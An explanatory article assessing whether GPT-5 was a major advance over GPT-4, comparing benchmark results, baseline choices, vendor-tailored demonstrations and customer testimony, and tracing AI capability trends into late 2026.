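A customer's own data can make an unchanged model look better. If an insurer asks whether one of its policies covers a burst pipe, a standard model can only answer based on typical policies. Once the seller's engineers add the policy's text to the question, the same model can find the relevant clause. The engineers can also reword the instructions until the answers suit the customer.

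A tester has to run both the old and new models with the same tailoring to separate its effect from that of the new model. In a hypothetical example, GPT-4 alone answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, GPT-4 with the company's documents answers 70, and the new model with the same documents answers 75. A customer who compares the demonstration with the plain GPT-4 he uses at work sees 35 more correct answers, only five of which are due to the new model.

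In a fair comparison, the customer also chooses the tasks before the seller sees them and marks the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Both models get the same tools and the same amount of time. There also have to be enough tasks, because if one model completes 14 of 20 and the other 16, the difference could easily be chance.

The research group Epoch AI later ran a test closer to this standard. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI chose the tasks and had no model to sell, although 11 tasks is a small sample. The accounts of the 2024 demonstration mention no such comparison.

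Published results can also be tailored. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) calls some of its examples "cherry-picked" and says the company tuned GPT-5 for particular coding products, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In one programming test, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short instruction to check its solutions thoroughly, and noted that the same instruction did not help o3. OpenAI disclosed these choices, so readers can allow for them, but a customer at a private demonstration may never learn of similar ones.

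### The case for a large step from GPT-4

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) called the model "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". The company's table for developers does not include the original GPT-4. The oldest model in the table is GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and GPT-5 beat even that by a wide margin. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students, GPT-5 scored 94.6% and GPT-4.1 scored 46.4%. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model must repair real software, GPT-5 scored 74.9% and GPT-4.1 scored 54.6%.

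According to Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)*, GPT-4 scored 36% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers each. That is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI reports a score of 86% for GPT-5.

The evaluation organisation METR uses a measure closer to real work. It records how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR estimated this "time horizon" at about five minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 at release. These figures are the time people need, not the time the model worked, and by definition GPT-5 failed half the tasks at its horizon. For 80% success, its horizon was 25 minutes.

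Altman had predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, and measured by time horizon, he was roughly right. Epoch AI tested a version of that claim and found that the time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Its site now lists a higher estimate for GPT-5, 3 hours 23 minutes, which would be about 38 times the figure it lists for GPT-4.

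Other benchmarks make the two steps harder to compare. By the time GPT-5 came out, models scored close to full marks on most tests that GPT-3 could do at all, so Epoch AI had to use different tests for each step. It favoured tests on which the earlier model had struggled, which left room for a large gain both times. Epoch AI acknowledged that this choice was subjective.

### The case that it disappointed

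People who followed AI closely compared GPT-5 with the best models of July 2025, and its gains over those were small. In OpenAI's own table, o3 scored 88.9% on AIME 2025 and 69.1% on SWE-bench Verified, less than six points behind GPT-5 on each. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so the difference there is fewer than two questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was even closer on SWE-bench Verified, scoring 74.5%, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. OpenAI had left out 23 of the test's 500 problems because they did not run reliably on its systems. Counting all 23 as failures would lower GPT-5's score to about 71.5%, so its 0.4-point lead over Claude Opus 4.1 is poor evidence that it was the better programmer.

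GPT-5 also lost to Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a month earlier, on ARC-AGI-2, a prominent test of reasoning. The test consists of visual puzzles in which a model must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, so memorised knowledge is of little use. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that GPT-5 scored 9.9% and Grok 4 about 16%. GPT-5 solved more puzzles per dollar, since it cost $0.73 per puzzle and Grok 4 cost between $2 and $4. But the lower price does not make up for the lower score, because OpenAI had promised a leap in intelligence.

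The forecaster Peter Wildeford titled his review *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*. He found that GPT-5 matched Google's and xAI's models on GPQA when Epoch AI ran the test, and that its lead on his preferred research benchmark was smaller than the margin of error. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, GPT-5 improved only as much as the trend would suggest. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) described the release as part of an industry-wide shift "from giant leaps to incremental gains".

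GPT-5 was more than a small step up from o3 on at least one test of the kind of agent work that the chief executive had heard about in 2024. In τ2-bench telecom, a customer service simulation, the model must use software tools while the customer also changes things. GPT-5 completed 97% of the tasks, compared with 58% for o3. In the airline version, however, GPT-5 scored 62.6%, slightly below o3's 64.8%.

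### Which model to compare it with

Much of the disagreement about GPT-5 is therefore about the baseline. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, shows the difference. Epoch AI sets GPT-5's score at 150, and only the gaps between models are meaningful.

| Measure | GPT-4 (March 2023) | o3 (April 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 36% | 83% | 86% |
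| METR time horizon, estimates at GPT-5's release | about 5 min | 1 h 32 min | 2 h 17 min |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, September 2026 data | 126 | 147 | 150 |

GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the index, according to Epoch AI. About 3 of those points came with GPT-4o, 14 with the full version of o1 in December 2024, 4 with o3, and the last 3 with GPT-5. Paying customers therefore already had most of the improvement before GPT-5 came out. GPT-5 would have looked like a much bigger advance if OpenAI had released nothing in between.

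The choice of baseline can also make GPT-5 look better. OpenAI advertised that GPT-5, when reasoning, was about 80% less likely than o3 to make a factual error. OpenAI's table for developers includes two LongFact tests, which check the facts in long answers. On these, o3's error rates were 5.2% and 6.8%, compared with 1.0% and 1.2% for GPT-5 and 0.7% and 1.1% for the older GPT-4.1. GPT-5 did beat GPT-4.1 on a third test, FActScore, but some of the advertised gain came from fixing a weakness in o3 that GPT-4.1 did not have.

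When the chief executive called GPT-5 "materially better" in March 2024, it made little difference whether the comparison was with GPT-4 or the best available model, because the two were practically equal. GPT-4 had led the index for about a year before Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it by a fraction of a point in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. By August 2025, GPT-4 was 21 points behind the best available model.

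Many ordinary users were still used to something much closer to the old baseline. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT, with a router that sends harder questions to a reasoning model, and gave free users access to it. A free user who had only used GPT-4o might have used a reasoning model for the first time, which fits the second half of Wildeford's title. But the router failed during the launch, so some early impressions were of a product that was not working as OpenAI intended.

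### What business customers said in August 2025

The original praise came from a business customer, so the closest available comparison is what business customers said about the finished model. OpenAI published several of their comments. Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding company Cursor, called GPT-5 "the smartest coding model we've used" and said it caught deeply hidden bugs and could finish long tasks. Windsurf, another coding company, said it made half as many errors using software tools as other leading models. Inditex, the Spanish fashion group that owns Zara, praised the depth of its reasoning.

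OpenAI chose these quotations for its own launch, and some came from companies whose products it had tuned the model to suit. The 2024 verdict has the same weakness, but the quotations are better evidence because the customers gave their names and several had run the model on their own private tests. Windsurf's claim about errors is also specific enough for someone else to check.

The most useful statement came from Yichao Ji, co-founder and chief scientist of Manus, which makes AI agents. He said that GPT-5 had performed better on Manus's internal benchmarks than any other single model the company had tested, and that it excelled "even before we tweaked a single line of code or tailored a prompt". If so, Manus's own tailoring cannot explain the result, though tailoring might explain the one in the 2024 demonstration. Ji did not publish the scores, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

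OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on an internal benchmark of demanding office work in more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics and sales. GPT-5 with reasoning matched or beat experts in roughly half the cases, and it outperformed o3. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 did better than o3 on several kinds of task while producing 50 to 80% less output. A business that pays by the amount of text a model produces could reasonably call that a material improvement even if the answers were only slightly better.

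### Did the long wait mean that progress had stalled?

Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* rejects some commentators' claim that GPT-5's release was a sign of AI "hitting a wall", calling it "a potent example of expectations shaping reality". But the claim had some basis. OpenAI's biggest training run had fallen short, and 29 months after GPT-4 its new flagship barely led the field. OpenAI had more experience with large models than almost anyone, so if it could not produce another leap, perhaps nobody could.

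But people had waited 29 months for a model called GPT-5, and models had kept improving in the meantime. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. On the day GPT-5 came out, the trend line for reasoning models was at 150.07, almost exactly GPT-5's score. Epoch AI fitted that line in September 2026 using data that included GPT-5, so the close match is unsurprising. A lasting slowdown after August 2025 would still have put later models further and further below the line.

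For a few months, a sceptic could have seen the start of a slowdown. GPT-5 Pro, listed in October 2025, raised the record by only 0.3 points while the trend climbed past 152. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153 in November, still about a point below the trend, and GPT-5.2 Pro was back on trend in December with 155. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from the same autumn, called it an incremental improvement and found progress in line with the trend. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Both descriptions were accurate, because small steps every few months can add up to a steep trend.

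A separate analysis by Epoch AI dates the acceleration even earlier, to April 2024, the month after the Business Insider story, when the best score on the index began growing about 90% faster. METR's time horizons began growing about 40% faster that October. Progress was therefore unusually fast for most of the wait for GPT-5.

By late 2026 there was little sign that AI progress had stalled. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that November, about six points above the trend line Epoch AI had fitted in September. The top score had risen 24 points in the 15 months since GPT-5, as much as in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5, first among 136 models at its release, had dropped to 71st of 242 in Epoch AI's listing. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 96%, compared with GPT-5's 10%, and the longest METR time horizon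 was 17 hours 25 minutes.

Benchmark scores can rise faster than a model's value to an employer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, including the two at the top of its index. That result describes the level the models had reached in 2026, and they could have been improving quickly while still falling short of the standard.
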